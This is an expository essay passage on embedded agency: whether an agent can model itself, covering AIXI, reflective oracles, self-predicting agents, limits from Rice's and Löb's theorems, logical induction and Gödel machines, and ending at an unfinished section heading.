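The example machine's second note is a correct forecast because the machine's program is simple and known in advance. An agent that has to learn about its world starts with many hypotheses and gradually drops the ones that predict badly. It can learn about itself this way only if at least one hypothesis describes a world that contains that agent.

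The best-known mathematical model of such a learner is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. At every step AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program can generate. AIXI gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a weight $w_\nu$, with larger weights for shorter programs, and predicts with the weighted sum

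$$\xi(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions}).$$

It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over time.

Suppose a 100-bit program generates the true environment, and AIXI gives that program a weight of $2^{-100}$. The sum then gives the actual percepts at least $2^{-100}$ times the probability that the true program gives them. Each bad prediction lowers the sum's probability relative to the true program's, and this ratio can't fall below $2^{-100}$, so AIXI can't keep predicting badly forever. MIRI points out that this guarantee holds relative to every computable predictor, so it doesn't require the world to be computable. But the known results on how well AIXI *acts* assume that the true environment is one of its hypotheses.

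### Why AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

That assumption fails in a world that contains AIXI because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, AIXI is uncomputable and the environments it considers are all computable. The reason is easiest to see for an agent that only predicts bits.

Suppose some program could compute the weighted sum's predictions. A second program could run it and always output whichever bit has the lower predicted probability. This second program is one of the hypotheses. If it is 500 bits long, the sum must give its output, however long, a probability of at least about $2^{-500}$. But the sum gives each new bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the first 1,000 bits is at most $2^{-1000}$. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute the predictions.

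AIXI therefore couldn't exist in a computable world. No finite agent could be AIXI either, because AIXI would have to run infinitely many programs and remember its entire history.

Limiting the resources doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a smaller version of AIXI considers only programs of up to 20 bits and runs each one for up to 1,000 steps per prediction. There are about two million such programs, so each prediction takes up to two billion steps. The agent is again far too slow to be one of its own hypotheses.

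AIXI also treats its own way of choosing actions as fixed. Its hypotheses describe how the environment responds to its actions, but not how the environment might rewrite the program that chooses them.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. Its hypotheses generate the whole history, including the agent's actions. But none of the hypotheses can carry out the calculation the agent uses to choose those actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assumed the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

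The test environment returns the agent's last action as the next percept. A person would notice this within a few rounds, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on the rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of correct percepts falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem because one of its hypotheses is exactly this environment, and the weight of that hypothesis doesn't depend on how strange the actions are.

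This result is limited because no program can generate the harmful sequences, and joint AIXI might never choose one. The problem is also partly technical, because some programs stop producing output, so joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets joint AIXI learn every deterministic environment of this kind, whatever the actions. Whether this also works for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

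### An oracle that answers questions about itself

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An agent with an oracle that determines whether any ordinary program stops could predict ordinary programs. But the agent would no longer be an ordinary program itself, and the oracle couldn't predict machines that use it. A stronger oracle could predict those machines, but not machines that use the stronger oracle.

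*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this hierarchy. Its oracle answers questions about machines that may consult the same oracle, and some of its answers are random.

The machines in question can also toss coins. A query consists of a machine $M$ and a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. If $M$ always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle $O$ must satisfy two conditions:

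$$P(M=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=1,$$
$$P(M=1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=0.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random with any odds.

Suppose $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle answers 1 for $p = 0.5$, 0 for $p = 0.75$, and 1 for $p = 0.625$. Each query halves the range that contains the true value, so the agent can narrow it to about a thousandth in ten queries without running $M$.

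Now let $M$ ask about itself, which it can do because the recursion theorem gives it its own code. It asks whether it outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then

$$P(M=1) = 1-q.$$

If $q$ is less than one half, $M$ outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 1, which makes $q$ equal to 1, a contradiction. If $q$ is more than one half, the oracle must always answer 0, which makes $q$ equal to 0, also a contradiction. If $q$ is exactly one half, $M$ outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with 0 or 1 with equal probability.

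The coin isn't always fair. If $M$ uses a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the only consistent oracle answers 1 with probability 0.3, and $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

With the oracle, $M$ can learn only the odds of each action, not which one it will take. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the oracle's answers to separate calls are independent, so a machine that asks the question in advance learns nothing about the answer it will get when it acts. Those odds can be correct even for a contrary agent, which would make any definite prediction of its action wrong.

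The conditions also don't fully determine the oracle's answers when a machine might run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.8. Between these, the conditions allow either answer, so the oracle's answers in effect determine how the runs that never end are counted.

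### Why a consistent oracle exists

Machines can query the oracle about each other in endless combinations, so finding a consistent answer for one awkward machine doesn't show that an oracle can answer every query consistently. The proof by Fallenstein and colleagues treats a possible oracle as an infinite list of numbers, one for each query, giving the probability that the oracle answers 1. A second list gives the probability that each machine outputs 1.

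Rules then correct the two lists. If a machine's next step is an ordinary calculation, its probability should equal that of the machine it turns into. If it tosses a coin or calls the oracle, its probability should be the weighted average over the possible results. The oracle's answer to a query should be 1 if the machine's listed probability is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If they are equal, the answer can be any number from 0 to 1. A pair of lists is a reflective oracle if it is one of its own possible corrections.

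The proof uses a generalised form of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees such a pair. The freedom at a tie is essential. For the contrary machine, the graph of the corrected probability against the oracle's present probability $q$ stays at 1 until $q$ reaches one half, then drops to 0. Without that freedom, the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, would pass through the gap. Allowing every value at the tie fills the gap with a vertical line, which the diagonal crosses at one half.

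This proof doesn't give a method for finding the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a search whose answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. At stage $k$, the search considers the first $k$ queries, runs each machine for at most $k$ steps, and allows only answers that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It keeps a set of answers if no violation has appeared so far, and tries to extend it at the next stage. If no extension works, it goes back and tries another set.

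Functions that a program can approach in this way are called limit-computable. The program can give a provisional answer at any time, and the answers get arbitrarily close to the right one, but nobody can tell how close they are at a given moment. This guarantee is weak enough that even whether a program ever stops is limit-computable, since one can guess that it doesn't and change the guess if it does. The search space is also enormous, with about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers at stage 10, although the search doesn't have to look at them all.

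A finite agent can do better if it needs only a few questions answered. Fallenstein and colleagues show that solving a game yields a consistent set of answers to a finite list of queries, provided the machines use only queries on the list and make a limited number of calls. For $n$ queries and at most $B$ calls per machine, the game has $n(2B+1)$ players, so ten queries with at most two calls per machine need 50 players.

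An agent could solve this game once and store the ten answers as a table of probabilities. The table could include questions about the agent's own choices, as long as the agent makes those choices by consulting the table. It wouldn't cover the calculation that produced the table. The probabilities can be irrational, so finite memory has to round them, and rounding can violate the conditions. If the oracle answers 1 to the contrary machine with probability 0.501, the machine outputs 1 slightly less than half the time, so the correct answer is always 0. An error of this size would hardly matter for most purposes.

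### Worlds that contain equally capable agents

Reflective oracles make it possible for an agent's hypotheses to include other agents just like it. To choose between two actions, the agent asks the oracle about a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V_1 - V_0 + 1}{2},$$

where $V_1$ and $V_0$ are the expected values of the actions on a scale from 0 to 1. If they are worth 0.8 and 0.6, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.6. The oracle confirms that this is more than one half, so the agent takes action 1. If they are worth the same, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

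The agent only writes a query to the oracle and acts on the answer. The query is about a machine that simulates the world, including any other agents in it. Those agents also choose by calling the oracle, so the simulation doesn't have to work through their reasoning. This avoids the usual regress ("I think that you think that I think").

Leike and colleagues used this to solve the grain-of-truth problem. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives some probability to the truth, including, in a game, the other players' strategies. If the players are Bayesians who choose the best response to their beliefs, the set of strategies they consider must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

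Small sets with this property are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. One such set contains the strategies that cooperate until some round $t$, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. A finite agent could store such a strategy as a single number. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set.

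Leike and colleagues consider the set of all environments that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute. Such a machine can also compute a Bayesian's weighted sum over this set and the best strategy in response to it. The set therefore contains its own ideal learners, unlike AIXI's. Because the set also contains every computable environment, the earlier argument about contrary bits implies that no ordinary program can compute this learner's predictions exactly.

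An agent may still act badly even if the truth is among its hypotheses. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents who play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. The first player wins if both coins show the same side, and the second wins if they differ. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. Each could do better, but each began with a strong belief that any other behaviour would lead to zero reward forever. They therefore never try anything else and never find out that these beliefs are false.

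Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again. If all the players do this, the probability that each is playing close to its best response approaches 1. In the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike calls the solution "purely theoretical" but suggests that its computable approximations could lead to practical methods.

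Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extended the work to agents with more than two actions. They also corrected the 2016 paper by supplying a solution to the original problem, in which Bayesian players know the game they are playing. That paper had not fully stated or proved one. The new solution's strategies are limit-computable, so a program can compute approximations that converge to them.

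Wyeth and colleagues doubt the assumption that all players use the same oracle, since different reflective oracles can give different answers. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Under one consistent oracle, both keep left, and under another, both keep right. Drivers who rely on different oracles would predict each other wrongly and crash. The assumption is much more reasonable when an agent uses an oracle to predict itself, because the same agent asks and acts.

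Wyeth and Hutter consider the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to embeddedness, partly because it is easier to approximate than AIXI itself. But they consider it seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a faster processor, so it is unclear what such an agent would conclude about improving itself.

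In the original formalism, Fallenstein and colleagues also assume that the laws of the agent's world are computable only with the help of the oracle. The agent is then an ordinary part of its world, but ordinary matter in that world can do things that no computer can.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in making the agent part of its world. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a group of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that this model assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. MIRI objects that the model defines a good agent by what a superintelligent designer outside the universe would choose to put in it, and that an embedded agent can't step outside the universe to make that choice.

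### Agents that predict their own actions

In most of this work, the agent predicts other agents as capable as itself but treats its own next action as a free choice. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is also uncertain about its own strategy. It keeps two predictors, one for percepts and one for its own actions. To choose an action, it estimates for each option how much reward would follow if it took that option now and then behaved as it predicts it will.

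Self-AIXI's self-model replaces much of the planning. A chess player with 30 legal moves at each turn can play its next three moves in 27,000 ways, even without counting the opponent's replies. Self-AIXI compares only the 30 moves available now and uses its self-model to predict the two after that.

Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's real strategy is among those it considers, but they didn't construct a set of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a set. They add that there are still gaps in the argument that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI. One is that the argument relies on a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold in any case.

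*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, November 2025) combines the two predictors into one. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs after every action it takes and every observation.

Such an agent can therefore learn about the rest of the world by observing its own behaviour. Suppose it considers two universes equally likely. In the first, it and another agent run similar programs, and each cooperates with probability 0.9. In the second, each cooperates with probability 0.5. The agent initially expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.7. Without observing the other agent, it then sees itself cooperate three times in a row, which has probability 0.729 in the first universe and 0.125 in the second. This raises the probability of the first universe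 to about 0.85, and the probability that the other agent will cooperate to about 0.84.

Meulemans and colleagues think this is a sound way to reason because similar agents often have a common origin or have found similar solutions to the same task. Their prior also gives more weight to universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents usually has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

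The agent also uses this reasoning to choose actions. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself, it treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate, and so it cooperates. This is evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had taken them. Causal decision theory ranks actions only by what they cause, and recommends defecting because the agent's choice doesn't affect the copy's. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and the mathematics of self-prediction doesn't settle the question.

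The main theorems assume a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's hypotheses include the real universe, with the agent and how it learns as part of it. Under this assumption, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Agents that satisfy it come close to an equilibrium in which each responds as well as it can to its own beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. This equilibrium can still be poor, because the agents may have false beliefs about actions they never try.

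To meet the condition, Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to reflective oracles, and prove that it exists. It can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same predictor. However, its hypotheses include every computable universe, so by the argument about contrary bits, no finite agent can run it exactly.

A finite agent can jointly predict its actions and percepts over a smaller set of universes. Meulemans and colleagues point out that current AI agents built on large pretrained models already predict both. An agent that uses the smaller set loses the guarantee, because the real universe probably isn't in it.

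Even the ideal version predicts only what the agent does and perceives. This behavioural self-model can be perfect without containing any of the agent's actual code.

### A self-model that computes answers on demand

John Wentworth's *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* starts from the machinery instead of behaviour. Besides its tape and head, his machine has channels that carry a few input bits, random bits and output bits at every step. Let $x_{i,t}$ be the content of cell $i$ at step $t$, $h_t$ the state and position of the head, and $c_t$ the content of the cell under the head. With $u_t$ for the input, $r_t$ for the random bits and $y_t$ for the output, the machine obeys

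$$x_{i,t+1} = f(i, x_{i,t}, h_t), \quad h_{t+1} = g(h_t, c_t, u_t, r_t), \quad y_t = k(h_t).$$

These three rules and the tape's starting contents make up the finite description that the machine stores by quining and consults when needed. Similar equations can describe the world that supplies the input. Some of the bits are random, so the answers are generally probabilities.

The difficulty is answering queries in time. If the machine needs ten real steps to simulate one, it will compute what a cell contains at step 200 only long after that step.

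The time limit removes some paradoxes. The machine emits something at every step, so "my output at step 200" always has a value. A program that has to emit the opposite of that value won't finish in time, so it will emit the "still working" signal.

The query "my first output that isn't 'still working'" is different, because there may be no such output. Wentworth mentions that the machine could instead use its random bits to answer 0 or 1 with equal probability. This answer is consistent, and a reflective oracle would give it too. But ordinary probability calculations wouldn't produce it, so the machine would need a new kind of reasoning.

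A finite agent could hold the rules and the description of its starting state. Wentworth suggests that it could also keep its raw input and look at it only when a question requires it, but the agent would soon run out of room for that input. He also suggests keeping only a summary of whatever is likely to matter later. The summary would fit in memory, but the agent could no longer work out its complete present state from it.

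### Estimating a better self from past results

An agent that could add memory or a faster processor has reason to predict how well it would do afterwards, but it can't run the calculations it would make with those extra resources. *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (Hibbard, 2014) proposed that the agent should estimate this from its own record.

Hibbard avoids infinite sets. By one physical estimate, the universe can hold no more than $10^{120}$ bits, so he uses programs with limited memory and histories of limited length. A calculation could then answer every question about what a program will do. He suggests that agents could therefore reason without the kind of arithmetic that leads to Löb's theorem and similar difficulties. This is correct in principle, but the calculation may need to go through more cases than the universe has bits. Hibbard considers limited memory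 and speed, and inaccurate models of the environment, more serious problems.

His agent stores its history of actions and observations. Looking back from step $t$, it also works out how well things went after each earlier action. If $u_j$ is how good the situation was at step $j$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later results count for less, the value it records for the action at step $i$ is

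$$\frac{u_i + \gamma u_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^{t-i}u_t}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}.$$

The division makes short and long records comparable. If $u$ is 0.6 for three steps and $\gamma$ is one half, the sum is 1.05, and dividing by 0.875 gives 1.2, which is what the action would be worth if $u$ stayed at 0.6 forever.

The agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations. It looks for the program that best explains the expanded history, favoring short ones. Since the history now includes how well the agent did, the program has to model the agent along with its environment. The agent uses this program to predict the value of each possible next action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't simulate its future self, so it needs no assumptions about what that self will be like.

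Hibbard's example is chess, where a program's strength rises in a fairly regular way with the number of moves it searches ahead. Someone who knows this relation can estimate the strength of a program that searches deeper before anyone builds it.

Of these formal agents, Hibbard's comes closest to what a finite machine could implement. Finding the best program still takes far too much computation, because the amount needed grows exponentially with the length of the history, so a real agent would have to approximate it. The approximation could be small and stay fairly current, because the agent revises the values as new results come in.

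The newest values are the least reliable, because the value of the latest action depends on a single step, as if the result of that step would continue forever. If the agent spends a step only installing new memory, that action at first gets a very low value, which rises only as the benefit appears in later steps. An agent that has never changed its hardware has no record of such a change, so its estimate depends on whether the program it found happens to extend correctly to a machine unlike any it has been.

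## Holding the code and knowing what it does

Hibbard's agent estimates how well it will do from its past results. An agent that holds its own code may not be able to work this out from the code instead, because having a program is different from knowing what it does. For example, a program could check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Anyone can hold this whole program in mind and follow every step, but it stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that conjecture since 1742.

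### Questions that no method answers for every program

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Turing's 1936 proof, which Gijsbers adapted to predictors, shows that no program can do this correctly in every case. For any program $H$ meant to do so, there is a program $D$ that runs forever if $H$ outputs "stops" for $D$, and stops if $H$ outputs "runs forever".

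Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that the same is true of almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. Examples are "it never outputs 1" and "it doubles any number it receives". In the proof, $D$ runs the supposed decider on its own code, then behaves like a program without the property if the answer is yes, and like a program with it if the answer is no.

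Facts about the code's text are much easier to establish than facts about what the code does. An agent that holds its code can count the instructions or check whether a "delete" command appears anywhere. But if the command does appear, there is no general method for determining whether the agent will ever reach it.

Both theorems are about methods that must work for every program. For one particular program and one yes-or-no question, a correct method always exists. Either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is right, but the agent still has to work out which.

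### When the memory is finite

Without input, the example machine must stop or start repeating itself within $2^{768}$ steps. An engineer can detect the loop by running two copies of the machine, one at twice the speed of the other. If the machine loops, the two copies will eventually be in the same state. The copies take about 1,536 bits of memory, plus a little for the program that compares them.

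A somewhat larger computer could therefore answer any question about such a machine's behaviour. If the machine takes input, a search through its states can still show whether any series of inputs would lead it to a given output. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) similarly considers the infinite domains of Rice's theorem irrelevant to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

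However, at a billion steps a second, $2^{768}$ steps would take about $5 \times 10^{214}$ years. Even the Goldbach program, limited to numbers of 256 bits, might have to check about $6 \times 10^{76}$ even numbers before it stopped or ran out of numbers. A proof of the conjecture would answer the question at once, so reasoning about code can be far quicker than running it. But nobody can count on finding one.

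The machine also can't have a general method that uses much less memory than the programs it analyses. Suppose $H$ uses 700 bits of memory and correctly determines whether any program that uses up to 768 bits will stop. The contrary program $D$ needs those 700 bits to run $H$, and perhaps 40 more to read its own code and reverse the answer. $H$ gets $D$ wrong even though $D$ uses only 740 bits, so no such $H$ can exist. With an overhead of 40 bits, $H$ would need more than 728 of the 768 bits, which leaves the agent hardly any room for other work.

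This doesn't stop the agent from understanding particular programs. The program that counts from 0 to 999 is easy to analyse, and engineers usually try to make their programs easy to analyse too.

### A machine that cannot tell which machine it is

Rice's theorem doesn't settle what one agent can know about itself, a question philosophers came to through a dispute about the human mind. In 1961 J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem proves people aren't machines. His reason was that for any consistent machine that proves theorems of arithmetic, there is a sentence that the machine can't prove but that a person can see is true. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1967 that a person has to know which machine the sentence is about to write it. Lucas's argument therefore leaves open the possibility that a person is a machine but can't tell which one.

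To make this precise, one needs a definition of what a machine knows. Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, imagines asking the machine to list everything it knows. The machine then "knows" a sentence if the sentence eventually appears on the list. The sentences are about whole numbers, but may also include the phrase "I know that". Alexander's axioms for such a machine are, in words:

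- It knows every tautology, such as "it is raining or it isn't" (or the equivalent for numbers).
- If it knows "if $A$, then $B$" and knows $A$, then it knows $B$.
- It knows the axioms of arithmetic.
- It knows that all of the above is true of it.
- Everything it knows is true. This property is called factivity.

Now consider two kinds of self-knowledge. A machine knows its own factivity if, for every sentence $A$, it knows "if I know $A$, then $A$". It knows its own code if there is some particular program $e$ such that, for every $A$, it knows "I know $A$ exactly when program $e$ lists $A$". Writing $K$ for "I know that" and $W_e$ for the set of sentences that program $e$ lists, these are

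$$K\big(K(A) \to A\big) \quad\text{and}\quad K\big(K(A) \leftrightarrow A \in W_e\big).$$

The logician William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that no machine satisfying the axioms can have both. The proof uses Gödel's method to construct, for any program $e$, a sentence $G$ equivalent to "program $e$ never lists $G$".

Suppose $G$ is false. Then program $e$ lists $G$. Since $e$ is the machine's own program, the machine knows $G$. Everything it knows is true, so $G$ is true, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore $G$ is true.

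That argument relies on arithmetic, the machine's code and the machine's factivity. A machine that knows all three can make the same argument, so it knows $G$. But then program $e$ lists $G$, which makes $G$ false, although the argument proved it true.

If the machine knows its code but not its factivity (that everything it knows is true), it can't get from "I know $G$" to "$G$ is true". If it knows its factivity but not its code, it can't get from "program $e$ lists $G$" to "I know $G$". In both cases, an outsider who has the missing fact can prove $G$, but the machine can't.

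### Machines with half of the knowledge

A machine can know either its exact code or that it is factive (that everything it knows is true) without knowing the other. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) starts from a list of axioms that includes the claim "my program is number $n$". For any $n$, one can write a program that lists everything that follows from these axioms. Usually this program isn't equivalent to program $n$, so the claim is false. But the recursion theorem guarantees that for some $n$ the two programs list exactly the same sentences. With that $n$ the claim is true, so all the axioms are true, and so is everything that follows from them. The resulting machine is factive and knows its exact code, but it doesn't know that it is factive.

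In 2000, Timothy Carlson proved a conjecture of Reinhardt's by constructing a machine with the opposite gap. It knows that it is factive and that some program lists exactly what it knows, but it doesn't know which program. Carlson needed deep theorems about infinite ordinal numbers, whereas a machine that knows it is factive but not that it has a code takes about a page to construct.

An agent that can read its program memory can usually find its code, so factivity is normally what it doesn't know. Alexander (2012) argues in *The Rule of Global Necessitation* that logicians should be more careful about assuming that an agent knows its own factivity, because many paradoxes disappear if the agent is factive but doesn't know it. This seems right for physical agents too, since they make mistakes and one that believed itself factive would usually be wrong.

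These machines are idealised, since each knows infinitely many sentences and an agent with a finite store can't hold or derive them all. But Reinhardt's contradiction uses only a few of those sentences. If a finite agent accepts that program $e$ lists what it asserts, accepts that whatever it asserts is true, and follows the few steps of the argument, it will assert $G$. Asserting $G$ makes $G$ false, so the agent will have asserted something false.

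### Löb's theorem

A machine that knows its code can still be limited in what it can know about its own truthfulness. Martin Löb proved such a limit in 1955 for formal systems of proof. Let $S$ be a system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if $S$ proves "if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$", then $S$ already proves $A$.

The proof uses a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $S$ proves $L$, then $A$". Assume that $S$ proves "if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$". One can then reason within $S$ as follows:

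1. Suppose $S$ proves $L$. Then $S$ also proves that it proves $L$, because checking a proof is simple arithmetic.
2. Combining these, $S$ proves $A$.
3. By the assumption, $A$ is true.
4. So if $S$ proves $L$, then $A$ is true. This is what $L$ says, so $S$ has now proved $L$.
5. Since $S$ has proved $L$, and can verify that it has, it proves $A$.

If $A$ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's theorem about consistency, which Popper used in his argument about self-prediction.

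The same reasoning applies to the machine that knows its exact code. It can know "if I know $A$, then $A$" only for sentences $A$ that it knows anyway, such as 1 + 1 = 2.

### Trusting a successor with the same code

This becomes a practical difficulty for an agent that acts only on proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which in turn approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They find that the most straightforward way to formalise such agents runs into Löb's theorem, a problem they call the Löbian obstacle.

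Suppose a controller opens a valve only after proving in $S$ that this is safe. Tonight it has to decide whether to hand over to a successor that runs the same code. From the code, the controller can prove that the successor will open the valve only if it has proved in $S$ that opening it is safe. To approve the successor, the controller also has to prove that if the successor proves that opening the valve is safe, then opening it will be safe. By Löb's theorem, the controller can prove this only if it can already prove that opening the valve will be safe, but the successor is meant to work out tomorrow what the controller can't work out tonight.

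The controller has all the facts about its successor's code, since that code is its own, but it lacks a proof that its own kind of proof is reliable. It faces the same difficulty when it leaves itself switched on overnight, because tomorrow's controller is also a successor.

A controller can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. For example, a controller that uses $S$ plus the axiom "whatever $S$ proves is true" can trust a successor that uses only $S$. But that successor can trust only a successor whose system is weaker still. A controller that starts with ten such axioms, each about the system below it, can start a chain of ten successors, each trusted by the one that built it.

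Alexander reports a similar pattern for groups of knowing machines. The machines can all know one another's exact codes, and each can know that every machine below it in a certain ordering is factive, that is, knows only true things. But no such machines exist if the ordering goes down forever and the machines also know some basic facts about infinite ordinals.

The obstacle applies to agents that require proof that a successor is safe, by the same standards they use for everything else. A designer can still make an agent that keeps running, or one that copies itself without requiring a proof.

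### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof, but an agent could instead trust its later conclusions to some degree. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about what a long computation will output. The algorithm revises these probabilities as a slow process supplies theorems one after another.

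Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. Their criterion is that no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

Suppose the price of "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents as $n$ grew. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who kept selling these shares would gain an average of 20 cents on each. The criterion therefore forces the price towards 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to guess the digits.

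An agent that used this algorithm could learn facts about its own code without running it to the end. If a program only produces outputs within a certain range, the algorithm learns to predict outputs in that range, often long before it could have computed them.

The algorithm also handles sentences about its own prices, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". Buyers would profit if the price were clearly below 50 cents, because the sentence would be true, and sellers would profit if it were clearly above, because the sentence would be false. The price therefore gets closer and closer to 50 cents, which is somewhat like the way a reflective oracle has to answer the contrary machine at random. The algorithm can estimate its own price accurately, but not precisely enough to determine whether it is above or below 50 cents.

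In place of "if I prove $A$, then $A$", Garrabrant and colleagues prove a weaker form of self-trust. Roughly, for a probability $p$,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) > p\big) \gtrsim p,$$

where $\gtrsim$ allows an error that shrinks over time. On the assumption that it will later consider $A$ more than 90 percent likely, the algorithm already considers $A$ at least about 90 percent likely.

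The condition on the later probability has to be slightly blurred, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains. One example is the sentence "tomorrow's price of this sentence will be below 50 cents", whose price tomorrow will be about 50 cents. If the algorithm could assume today exactly which side of 50 cents that price will fall on, it would know whether the sentence is true. Today's beliefs would then be better than tomorrow's, so the algorithm would have no reason to defer to tomorrow's.

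This shows how a reasoner can trust its later self without contradiction, but it is far from something a finite agent could use. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the algorithm wastes resources, doesn't make decisions, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider agents that do make decisions. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem is no obstacle to probabilistic reasoners. Armstrong didn't show that such reasoners would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

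### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber kept the demand for proof and asked what it would achieve. His Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the costs and rewards, what the designer knows about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. (Including the code isn't circular, for the same reason that a quine isn't.)

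The machine searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it would bring more expected reward than continuing to search. When the machine finds both, it switches. The new program may replace any part of the old software, including the proof search.

The machine's state changes while it searches for a proof, so the proof has to be about a stated later moment, and the machine waits for that moment before it switches. The machine can also read parts of its memory and add what it finds to the proof as a timestamped theorem, such as "at step 7,775,555, bits 6 to 9 were 1001". It first checks whether those bits might change while it reads them, and doesn't read them if they might. It may be able to deduce from the code some values that it can't read this way, such as the marker for the next instruction.

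Schmidhuber proves that every switch is globally optimal in one sense. The alternative is to keep searching, and its value already includes every better program the search might find later. So if the proof is right, switching now is better than waiting for something better.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they seem to need to be true as well, because a consistent system can still prove false statements, including ones about which program will earn more. The designer can make sure the axioms are true, but the machine can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so it is in much the same position as the machine that knows its code but not its factivity.

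The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever switch. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful within its time and memory. He thinks some proofs may be easy, for example that doubling the speed of part of the proof search is worth the short time the change takes. Löb's theorem suggests that even this could be difficult. A faster search is better only if the later switches it leads to are good, and the machine can't assume they will be good just because it will have proved that they are.

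Current systems that rewrite themselves do so without proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that edit their own code and favour versions that score high on software engineering tests. These systems are built on the assumption that a high-scoring version will also lead to better versions later.

### Can an automatic test recognise an improvement?

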